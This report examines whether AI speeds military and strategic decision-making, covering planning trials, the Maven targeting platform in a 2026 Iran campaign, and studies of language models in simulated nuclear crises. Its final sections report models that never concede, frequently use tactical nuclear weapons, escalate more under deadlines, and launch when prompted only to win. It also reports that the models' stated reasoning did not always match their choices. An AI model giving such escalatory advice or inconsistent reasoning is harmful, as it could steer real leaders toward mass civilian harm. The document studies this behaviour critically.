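# How AI could change the speed and quality of military and diplomatic strategic decision-making

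## The argument that AI could outrun democratic deliberation

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and security argue that AI will speed up strategic decisions until democratic deliberation can no longer keep pace. Strategic decisions are the choices a state's leaders make about its aims, starting or ending wars, and bargaining with other states. Governments have begun to use AI to inform these choices, mainly in the staffs and agencies that report to leaders. Most attention now goes to large language models, which learn from text and can analyse, write and plan. Deliberation means the exchange of reasons, before a binding choice, among people entitled to a say, such as ministers in a cabinet or members of a legislature. If the argument is right, a democracy will have to bypass that exchange or lose ground to its rivals.

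The uses on public record lie mostly below the level of national leaders. NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System, a software platform for military headquarters, was fully operational; some 550 people had used it at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre, according to Smith (2026), in Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I*. US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven during Operation Epic Fury, as Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report. And in January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered work on AI agents for "decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution" in the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). (A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.)

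### Levels and stages of a decision

Military writers sort decisions into three levels, and the Falklands War of 1982 illustrates each. The British cabinet made a strategic decision when it sent a naval task force to retake the islands from Argentina. Operational planning turns a strategic aim into a campaign, which in this case meant choosing San Carlos Water as the landing place and working out which ships and troops should arrive there in what order. A battalion commander made a tactical decision when he chose how to attack the trenches at Goose Green. An AI system that picks targets faster speeds up tactical decisions but not the decision about whether to fight. The levels still affect one another, because leaders can only choose a campaign that somebody has planned, so faster operational planning gives them military options sooner.

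Decision time runs from the first sign of a problem to an authorised order or message. It has four stages:

- noticing, when someone sees that troops are massing or a treaty partner is cheating;
- analysing, when intelligence staff work out what the signs mean;
- producing options, when planners write courses of action, each a complete plan that a commander or leader could choose;
- deliberating and authorising, when the people entitled to a say argue over the options and someone with the authority signs.

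The time it takes to carry out an order is not part of the decision time, but it affects how much a faster decision helps. The British cabinet approved the Falklands task force on 2 April 1982, the day of the Argentine invasion, and the main landing took place on 21 May, so shortening the cabinet's discussion by six hours would have changed little.

AI speeds up some of these stages more than others. Smith lists retrieval, synthesis, comparison, scenario generation and the production of alternative courses of action as the tasks that machines now do far faster than unaided people. All of them are part of analysing or producing options. Suppose, as an invented example, that noticing takes one day, analysing three, producing options two and deliberating four. If AI cuts the five days of analysis and option-writing to half a day, the total falls from ten days to five and a half. Deliberation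 still takes four days, but its share of the total rises from 40 to 73 per cent, which makes it the obvious place to look for further time savings.

Military writers often describe the same sequence with John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, was using the expression "operating inside the OODA loop" by the mid-1970s but did not write down what the loop was, and as late as 1989 he still described four steps in a line. *The OODA Loop and Lean* explains that his more complicated sketch of June 1995 has orientation at its centre, shaped by genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences and new information. A path that Boyd called implicit guidance and control runs from orientation straight to action, so people who understand their situation well can act without stopping for an explicit decision.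 The diagram in Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* also labels the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test". People who cite the loop in debates about AI usually take it to mean that the side with the faster loop wins. In the sketch, however, how well each side understands what it sees matters at least as much as speed, and cabinet members argue about how to understand a situation.

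### Why a good decision can turn out badly

The quality of a decision, as distinct from its speed, is how well it fits the decider's aims and the evidence available at the time, regardless of luck in the outcome. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger gives the example of the German attack on France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main blow would fall and sent it through the Ardennes. Had French and British generals recognised the plan sooner and diverted their forces, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. Such a defeat would not have made the German decision any worse. Weisiger argues that even the best option an AI adviser might identify would still be a gamble.

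Competition makes it harder to judge strategic advice by its results. A sensible opponent plays what game theory calls a mixed strategy, varying its choices unpredictably so that no single reply always beats it. Even a perfect strategist would then lose a good share of the time. The outcome of a single war is therefore poor evidence of whether an AI system gives sound strategic advice.

### Two routes into the resort to force

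Most research on military AI concerns weapons and targeting in wars that have already begun. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) instead study the resort to force, which is the decision to begin a war or military intervention. They describe two ways AI could become part of this decision.

One way AI could outrun democratic deliberation is through decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends while a person, at least formally, makes the final decision. Such a system might estimate whether a neighbour's troop movements are an exercise or preparation for an attack, or predict how the neighbour would respond to reinforcing the border. Erskine and Miller cite reports that a security consultancy, Rhombus Power, and contractors working with US special forces have already tested systems for predicting attacks. The worry is that automation bias, the tendency to accept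 a machine's output without enough scrutiny, could reduce a leader's part to endorsing a recommendation that nobody in the room can audit.

The other route is automated self-defence, in which a government allows a system to respond to an attack without a new human decision. Such a system might respond to a cyberattack within seconds, or two states' autonomous underwater vehicles might meet, misinterpret each other's actions and start a fight that neither government chose. Deeks (2024), in *Delegating War Initiation*, adds the example of defence against hypersonic missiles, which states may come to believe they have to automate, and argues that automating it could amount to delegating the start of a war to a machine. Leaders can still deliberate about such a system, but only in advance, when they set the conditions under which it may act.

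Governments have so far refused to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller find very little inclination anywhere to do so, and they point to the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that such decisions should stay under human control. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suggests that a weaker state that is losing ground might find the idea attractive.

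Erskine and Miller call a more direct role for AI in decisions on war "imminent and inevitable", though later in the same article they call their proposal speculative. They expect this role because AI has spread through medicine, aviation and criminal justice, states feel they must match their adversaries, and technology companies now have a commercial interest in military sales. These are decent reasons to expect adoption, but they do not show that any cabinet has yet gone to war on a model's recommendation.

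### The argument in five premises

Writers who warn that AI will outrun democratic deliberation tend to defend one or two steps of the argument and assume the rest. The full argument is as follows.

1. AI greatly shortens analysis and planning.
2. Its advice is good enough, and leaders can check it quickly enough, for them to act on it.
3. The time saved survives the rest of the institution.
4. Faster decisions give an advantage that rivals must match.
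5. Deliberation cannot speed up as much without losing its purpose.

Therefore democracies must either bypass deliberation or lose ground.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If a model produces a campaign plan in an hour but staff then need four days to check whether it is sound, most of the time saved is lost. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines a "virtual Bismarck" advising a government on geopolitical strategy, and expects powerful AI to make diplomacy and military strategy substantially more effective. His prediction concerns the quality of advice and leaves open how a leader facing a deadline could tell a brilliant recommendation from a plausible bad one.

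Reviews, approvals, poor data, rivalries and gaps in training can also limit the gain, because they make acting slower than planning on paper. The technical steps of cyber operations already run at machine speed, but the operations as a whole can still be slow, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), because people and bureaucracies have to work through operational and strategic concerns. Handing those choices to a superhuman machine might not remove the delay, because the people with a stake in the outcome often want different things and have not said what, so someone would still have to find out.

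According to the same paper, fear that an adversary will delegate its decisions to AI may do more to spread the practice than any advance in what AI can do. So the premise that rivals must match each other's speed could shape behaviour even if it were false, as long as leaders believed it. "Speed wins", the phrase people quote most on this subject, appears in Hegseth's strategy in a passage about how fast the US military should adopt new AI tools, not how fast a president should decide on war.

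Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, argues in *The Politics of Speed* (2026) that diplomacy, law and democratic oversight are slow by design, to weigh consequences and build legitimacy. Practice usually falls short of this ideal. *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* points out that legislatures in the United States, Britain and France already struggle to keep a role in military operations abroad, and that even constitutions that require legislative consent often let the executive respond to a sudden attack without it. Shorter decision times would widen this exception.

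Some writers argue that states need not choose between bypassing deliberation and falling behind their rivals. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) proposes slowing the process through mandatory human review at points where a conflict might escalate and fixed delays before especially risky decisions. But if speed does give an advantage, a state that slows down alone gives that advantage to its rival. The proposal works best where speed matters less than people suppose, or where the rival accepts the same delays.

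### Faster deciding and faster events

People in this debate often conflate the claim that AI makes deciding faster with the claim that it makes the events that call for decisions come faster. The two claims have nearly opposite consequences for deliberation.

AI can speed up staff work, but ministers may still have less time to deliberate if the crisis itself speeds up. Suppose, using the same invented figures, that a reply is due in ten days. Without AI, noticing the crisis, analysing it and writing options takes six days, which leaves ministers four to deliberate. With AI, this work takes a day and a half, which leaves them eight and a half. If the faster crisis requires a reply in five days, ministers have only three and a half days even with AI, less than they originally had without it. A democracy that refused to use AI in the faster crisis would reach the deadline before its planners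 had finished.

Writers give different reasons for expecting AI to speed up events. Marwala describes a feedback loop between machines. One state's system predicts aggression and triggers a defensive posture, the other state's system classifies that posture as preparation for an attack, and its response appears to confirm the original prediction. This could start a "flash war" that escalates before diplomats can speak. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), point instead to technological progress. They expect AI to compress decades of invention into a few years, and call the result asymmetric acceleration because human thinking and institutional schedules do not speed up with the technology. The United States, for example, began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. *Preserving security in a world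 with powerful AI* (2025) warns that on such timescales it might be impossible to stay ahead of an adversary whose science AI has accelerated.

The premise about rivalry connects the two claims. When one state decides faster and acts on its decision, events move faster for its opponent. The time a democracy has to deliberate therefore depends partly on how other governments use AI, and a democracy that speeds up its own decisions may leave everyone else less time.

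### Who holds the argument and who doubts it

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, makes a strong version of this argument. In Gultasli's interview *Tom Davidson*, he suggests that crises may one day unfold perhaps ten times faster than in the past, though he says he cannot fully defend that figure there. He suggests that democracies will then have to centralise power or, as he prefers, build AI into their own institutions. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, expects speed and skill in decision-making to give militaries a decisive advantage, and sees AI reducing the opportunities for political intervention. The warning predates today's models, and Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, traces it to Paul Scharre's work on autonomous weapons and James Johnson's on nuclear deterrence.

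Weisiger doubts that better or faster decisions would bring the decisive victories that would make rivals race to match them. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that as machines make prediction easier, good data and clear human judgement become more valuable, and war tends to make both scarce. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence research centre, expects the advantage to go to whoever combines speed with judgement rather than to whoever has the fastest system. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The 30-Day problem* disputes the dilemma itself, arguing that democracies can become faster without giving up their institutional checks.

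## How much faster AI makes military planning

The first premise of the argument is that AI greatly shortens analysis and planning. US forces have tested this in several trials, where AI did anything from cutting the time by about a third to making the work several hundred times faster. Much of this variation seems to come from how broad the task was. AI speeds up small, well-defined problems the most, and the work of a whole staff far less.

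### The Air Force trials at Nellis

The most quoted result comes from a trial the US Air Force held in September 2025 at a centre in Las Vegas attached to Nellis Air Force Base. It was the third in a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Six companies and one in-house team brought planning software, and American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same kinds of problem without it. The problems ranged from routine ones, such as planning an air strike or moving aircraft after damage to their home base, to more unusual ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift. Each answer was a small-scale course of action. For a bomber attack, for example, it covered the route, refuelling, reconnaissance and suppression of enemy air defences.

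According to the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the software produced courses of action in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans "viable and tactically valid", against 48 per cent of the human ones. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains that "viable" meant roughly that a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces available. It did not mean that the plan was the best, or even wise.

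The 97 per cent figure is for a single tool, the best in the trial. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the trial, said that people and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to tables of missile and jammer performance. The company behind the tool had first put all the data into a standard form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages. The "under a minute" figure excludes this preparation, which someone would have to do, or automate, in a real crisis.

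The human score needs as much caution. The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training, allowed them an hour and kept them under pressure. Most knew air operations but not space, cyber or naval ones, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. Many forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, while the best software did not. The 48 per cent was therefore scored by stressed people in an unfamiliar field, and a practised planning staff might do much better.

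Several other conditions made the trial easier than a war. Software teams worked in a two-week sprint, and the organisers entered the weather by hand because the simulation could not fully handle it. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions", which were a good foundation but still needed people to finish them. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out.

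An earlier trial in the series showed a larger speed advantage. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the software wrote ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff wrote three in about 16 minutes, which makes the software about 400 times faster per plan. But Major General Robert Claude said that not all of its plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was as accurate as the human teams, and that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent.

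In the same trial, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, more than any commander could read in the time, so how fast software writes options is a poor measure of how fast a headquarters can plan. The Air Force finished another round in September 2026. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports results from that round on cooperation between the Air Force and Space Force and on quicker ways of buying software, but gives no new timings.

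### Planning by a whole staff

A plan for one engagement is a small part of what a headquarters produces. US Army headquarters use a seven-step process to turn orders from above into orders for their own units. In the second step, mission analysis, the staff read the order they have received, study the ground and the enemy, and identify their tasks, the limits on what they may do, and their assumptions. They start developing courses of action only after this analysis.

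In *Enhancing Mission Analysis*, Weist and Kepley (2026) timed students doing mission analysis at the Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students working largely by hand took about five hours. Two students with AI agents took two hours, spending the first setting up the agents and the second producing the analysis. The saving in labour was larger, from about 70 person-hours to four.

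The pair's briefing was not as good as the human version, however. Weist and Kepley rated it 60 per cent equivalent, or 90 per cent excluding slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. It also lacked risk assessments, which the article attributes to the agents' instructions, but its problem and mission statements were clearer than the human ones. The agents ran on models of the GPT-4.1 generation. Newer models are much better, so the gap in quality would probably be smaller if the test were repeated today.

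Three captains of the 101st Airborne Division describe a fuller trial in an article for the Modern War Institute. At a training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana, their brigade staff used AI tools across the planning process and completed three operations orders in about 23 hours each. The captains were most impressed by a clerical use, turning a spoken plan into a written order. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead planner stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while a transcription tool ran. Half an hour later the staff had a first draft of the order in the Army's format.

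The brigade's officers devised the courses of action themselves, a step the tools at Nellis performed in under a minute. The captains think this is the right division of labour. The machine's drafts also contained invented names and wrong travel times, which section chiefs had to catch. The captains believe the brigade worked faster than most others at the centre, but they had no control group, and 23 hours is still much longer than the times reported from Nellis.

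Thunderforge is a Pentagon project that aims to bring AI to planning for a whole theatre of war. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, chose Scale AI to lead it, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners (Breaking Defense, *AI for war plans*, 2025). Its first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The planned uses included campaign development, allocating resources across a theatre and "strategic assessment" (DefenseScoop, 2025). By June 2025 Indo-Pacific Command was about to try the tools in Pacific Sentry, its annual exercise against a simulated enemy (Defense One, *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025).

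Planning teams using Thunderforge reportedly finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster, and their work was at least as good as that of control groups. A press summary, *Breaking Defense Highlights Agentic AI for Faster Military Mission Planning* (2026), attributes this commonly cited figure to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization". The summary also says that AI agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, where specialist programmers used to take weeks.

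The 36 per cent figure circulates mainly through the vendor, Scale AI. The summary also describes a Scale AI eBook, and a sponsored page for that eBook, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, advertises the same percentage cut in "strategic and operational planning time". This turns a result about one step into a claim about planning as a whole. Neither text identifies the testers, the number of planners who took part or how long they worked. The phrase "36 per cent faster" is also ambiguous. A ten-hour job would take 6.4 hours if it means less time, but about 7.4 if it means a higher rate of work. The figure is modest enough to be believable, but until somebody publishes the test it deserves no more weight than other vendors' claims.

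Mission analysis may also be where planners find AI most useful. A teacher and a graduate of a military planning course, writing in War on the Rocks, found from surveys and usage data that planning teams used an AI tool most during this step and less in later ones. The few who kept using it reported better answers in the later steps, so lack of practice may explain part of the decline.

### What Maven does

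The boldest claims about AI's speed in an actual war concern the Maven Smart System, the platform that US Central Command used against Iran. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, and the data company Palantir became its main contractor after Google withdrew in 2018. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington research centre, describes the path from sensor to strike:

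1. The platform gathers drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst reviews the machine's label and confirms or corrects it.
4. The software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel.
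5. A user chooses one, orders the strike and watches its effects through the surveillance feeds.

Language models let users ask questions about all this material in ordinary English. They can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

Most of the time saved comes from staff no longer carrying information between machines. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Analysts sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

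The best-documented gain is a smaller staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a renowned Iraq War targeting cell that had more than 2,000.

### The pace of the Iran campaign

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven. According to Hvylya, an unnamed source quoted in The Washington Post said that Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations".

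General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, instead described the opening strikes as the culmination of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against that set of targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. If so, much of the first day's list existed before the war, and the 1,000 targets mainly show how fast US forces could strike. A high count also doesn't show that the targets were the right ones. Bombs hit a primary school in Minab that day and killed more than 170 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

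CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, the 38th day of the campaign. That is about 342 a day. Maven could supposedly have supplied far more. If 1,000 a day was a tenfold gain, the older methods produced about 100. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* says language models increased output another fivefold, which would bring the total to 5,000 a day. At that rate, Maven could have produced all the campaign's targets in under three days.

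The daily pace also fell as the war went on. The table combines the first day's count with the running totals in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026), and in the sheet of 6 April. The figures are approximate because CENTCOM rounds its totals.

| Days of the campaign | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
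| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2–13 | 5,000 | 417 |
| 14–29 | 5,000 | 313 |
| 30–38 | 2,000 | 222 |

So the supply of targets from software probably didn't limit the campaign. Aircraft, crews, munitions and a dwindling number of targets worth hitting are likelier limits. Chomsky's *Operation Epic Fury* reports that the White House counted just over 10,200 air sorties in the 38 days, or about 270 a day. Some bombers flew round trips of more than 30 hours from the United States, which faster targeting can't shorten. It's also possible that the figure of 5,000 a day is too high. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on Maven's performance in the war when Al-Monitor (2026) asked.

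Reports on the war often confuse the number of targets with the number of strikes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, spoke of "13,000 targets in 38 days", and the Breaking Defense article that quotes him also describes 13,000 airstrikes. One aircraft can hit several targets on a flight, and a large target may need several strikes. Official counts of flights are also inconsistent. Central Command reported more than 11,000 "combat flights" by day 29, more than the White House's total of sorties for all 38 days.

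The targets that appeared after the fighting began are a better test of speed. Caine said there were more than 4,000 of these among the 13,000, according to LatestLY, or at least 105 a day. A mobile missile launcher may move within minutes, so cutting the time between detection and strike can determine whether the strike hits it. The time saved hardly matters for a headquarters building that planners chose two years earlier.

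Other recent air campaigns reached a similar pace. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, calculates that Israel struck about 478 targets a day in Gaza in the first weeks after the attacks of 7 October 2023. Israel's military said it struck 1,600 targets in Lebanon in 24 hours in September 2024. Israel also has AI targeting tools, so the comparison cannot show how many targets either country would have struck without them.

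### Adoption ahead of measurement

Armed forces are buying these systems faster than they publish tests of them. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent programme with its own line in the budget. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users, based on Palantir's growth claims. NATO's version brings the same kind of software into headquarters that plan for many countries.

Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and, according to Richards and Arrington, turns what it finds into options for commanders "within seconds". People still select the targets. The speed claim comes from the Pentagon's own announcement and, like the Nellis figures, covers only the time taken to produce options, not the time commanders take to choose between them. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders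 new target options ‘within seconds’*, notes continuing concern about the power of such agents and who governs them.

The U.S. Army also hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds with COA-GPT, an experimental planner that it tried out in California in July 2026. The Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) states this aim but reports no measured saving. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that early results from military AI have in some cases fallen short of the hype.

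### From targeting to strategic choice

Nearly all of this evidence concerns targeting or the planning of battles and campaigns. The Nellis trials, the brigade's orders and most of what is known about Maven involve decisions like how to attack Goose Green in the Falklands example. Thunderforge is closer to the choice of San Carlos Water as a landing place, and its reported time saving is the smallest of those measured. The trials' methods differ too much for a firm comparison, but the results give little reason to expect AI to speed up campaign planning 400-fold, as it did a narrow task.

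Campaign planning is also harder to score. In *A challenging case for Artificial Intelligence*, Turner, Leggatt and colleagues tested early AI assistants for Britain's defence laboratory in 2024, using the 1943 Allied invasion of Sicily as their scenario. One assistant took 10 to 15 minutes to map who had an interest in an issue and how they might react. Turner and colleagues argue that planning at this level has no correct answers, only better and worse ones that people can tell apart in retrospect. The Nellis test of viability would not help much in choosing between such plans, since several landing places in the Falklands might have passed it.

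None of these trials timed a strategic decision, such as whether to send the task force at all. Thunderforge's intended uses include "strategic assessment", but no result is given for it. AI would probably still save some time, because a leader's advisers also spend much of their time collecting and comparing information, the work that Maven shortens most. Any figure for that saving would be a guess. If AI saved only 36 per cent of the time spent on analysis and option-writing in the invented ten-day decision above, the whole decision would still take more than eight days.

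## How well AI models judge in a crisis

The second premise requires AI's advice to be good enough for leaders to act on. Researchers have tested this mostly by putting language models in charge of simulated countries and recording how far they escalate, or raise the violence or stakes of a conflict. The models' choices vary so much with each test's rules and wording that nobody can yet infer from them how a model would advise a real government. Models do much better at forecasting, where their predictions can eventually be checked against what happened, and the best now roughly match professional forecasters.

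### One turn of a simulated nuclear crisis

Kenneth Payne of King's College London describes the most detailed of these tests in *AI Arms and Influence*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power has better technology and more warheads, while the other has a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

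A turn goes as follows:

1. Each model assesses the crisis, the opponent's honesty and its own skill at forecasting.
2. It predicts the opponent's next action and states its confidence in the prediction.
3. It announces what it intends to do, then privately chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. It also has to explain how the choice fits its prediction.
4. The program reveals both actions at once, so neither model can react to the other's choice.
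5. Territory shifts towards the side that escalated further, in proportion to the gap, and both sides lose forces.
6. An action at the nuclear level, even a mere warning, carries a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that makes it one to three steps more severe. Only the model whose action went wrong learns that it was an accident.
7. A side that is far enough ahead in territory wins. Otherwise both models see the updated record and play another turn.

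The models choose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne adapted from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Eight options are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returns all forces to their starting positions, and the other 21 escalate from diplomatic protest through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, with the first use of a tactical nuclear weapon at 450, but the models saw only the descriptions.

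No model chose any of the eight concessions, however badly it was losing. The mildest option they took was returning to starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

The rules explain part of this. Territory goes to whoever escalates further, so a model that concedes loses territory, even where a concession in a real crisis might have ended it. The scoring also discounts threats against cities until someone has used a nuclear weapon, which favours using one. Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the models read that the enemy might launch within hours and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Gemini launched the tournament's only deliberate all-out nuclear attack in that scenario. But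 no model tried a symbolic concession in some 650 choices, and the scoring can hardly explain that, because such a concession scores just five points below returning to the starting positions.

### The effect of a deadline

Nine of the games were open-ended, with only a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, though many finished sooner. The median of GPT-5.2's highest escalation score in each game was 175 in the open-ended games, which represents moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median rose to 900, which lies between threatening the enemy's cities and giving a final warning. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against the other models but won three-quarters of those with a deadline.

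In one of these games, Claude was well ahead with one turn left. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve, and lost when GPT-5.2 threatened its cities.

If AI makes crises move faster, leaders will ask for advice under this kind of time pressure, and a model that looked cautious in a slow test might not stay cautious. However, Payne's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline, because the games with and without deadlines used different scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers, while the games with deadlines included a feared first strike and an attempt to overthrow the government. The games also ended at the deadline, with territory deciding the winner, so a model could escalate on the last turn without facing retaliation.

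GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war, both times because the accident rule turned a lesser move into attacks on cities. It had chosen several tactical nuclear strikes in one game and a final warning in the other. The strikes were reckless by any ordinary standard, but the model did not choose all-out war in either game. Twenty-one games are too few for firm percentages, and newer models have replaced all three models tested.

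The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning across 21 crises, or about 37,000 words per crisis. Payne points out that the total is three times the 260,000 words on record from President Kennedy's committee during the Cuban Missile Crisis, but the models wrote only a seventh as much per crisis. Their reasoning also did not always guide their choices. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that its restraint was inviting attack but stayed restrained.

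### A benchmark with 380,000 answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses many short questions, whereas Payne followed a few crises at length. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and at Scale AI, one of the companies building Thunderforge. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Half are about escalation in a crisis, and the rest cover arms control, other states' nuclear programmes and whether to build nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by putting different real countries in the decision-maker's role and adding sentences to the text. Eight models answered each prompt five times.

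In the escalation scenarios, each model advised a nuclear-armed state and picked one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent across models. Jensen and colleagues worry that such advice could help make nuclear threats seem normal.

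The models' answers also varied between runs, even though only the order of the options changed. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and in 24 per cent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked only once would not see this variation. Consistent models were not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight and chose nuclear use most often.

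The models' answers varied widely depending on which country was in the decision-maker's role. Averaged across the models, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up 31 per cent of the answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries' nuclear doctrines differ. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But if American planners used a model to play North Korea in an exercise, and it exaggerated the country's readiness to make nuclear threats, the exercise would prepare them for a more aggressive opponent than the real one.

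A model that is cautious in a crisis won't necessarily favour cooperation on arms control. Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, yet it declined to cooperate in 69 per cent of its arms-control answers. The limited choice of answers may partly explain this. When the researchers added "none of the above" in a small sample, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation.

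The benchmark has no correct answers and no human answers to compare with the models', and a model cannot consult an ally or ask for more information before it chooses. Single questions also can't show how a model's advice might drift during a long crisis. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of targeting decisions with three older models and found that the models accepted more civilian harm per strike as the crisis went on. Those were tactical decisions, but similar drift in strategic advice would be serious.

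### The same model in different tests

Both of these studies tested GPT-5.2, as did a third, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). In the third study, the model advises the only nuclear power in a fictional contest, which has reached its last move. Launching destroys the opponent, guarantees victory and brings no retaliation. The prompt includes the leadership's expectation that it will win, but nothing about civilians or ethics.

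| Test | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, five options, no score | Under 2% of answers |
| *AI Arms and Influence*, no deadline | Up to 40 turns; escalating gains territory | 17% of games |
| *AI Arms and Influence*, deadline | Limit of 12 to 20 turns; escalating gains territory | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One move; launching always wins | 93–100% of answers |

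Some rows count whole games and others count single choices within a game, but the results vary too widely to reflect a fixed attitude to nuclear weapons. Much of the variation probably comes from what each test rewards. The prompt in Touchent's game mentions only winning, so a model that launches is following its instructions. That is still worrying, because a real government could write a similar prompt.

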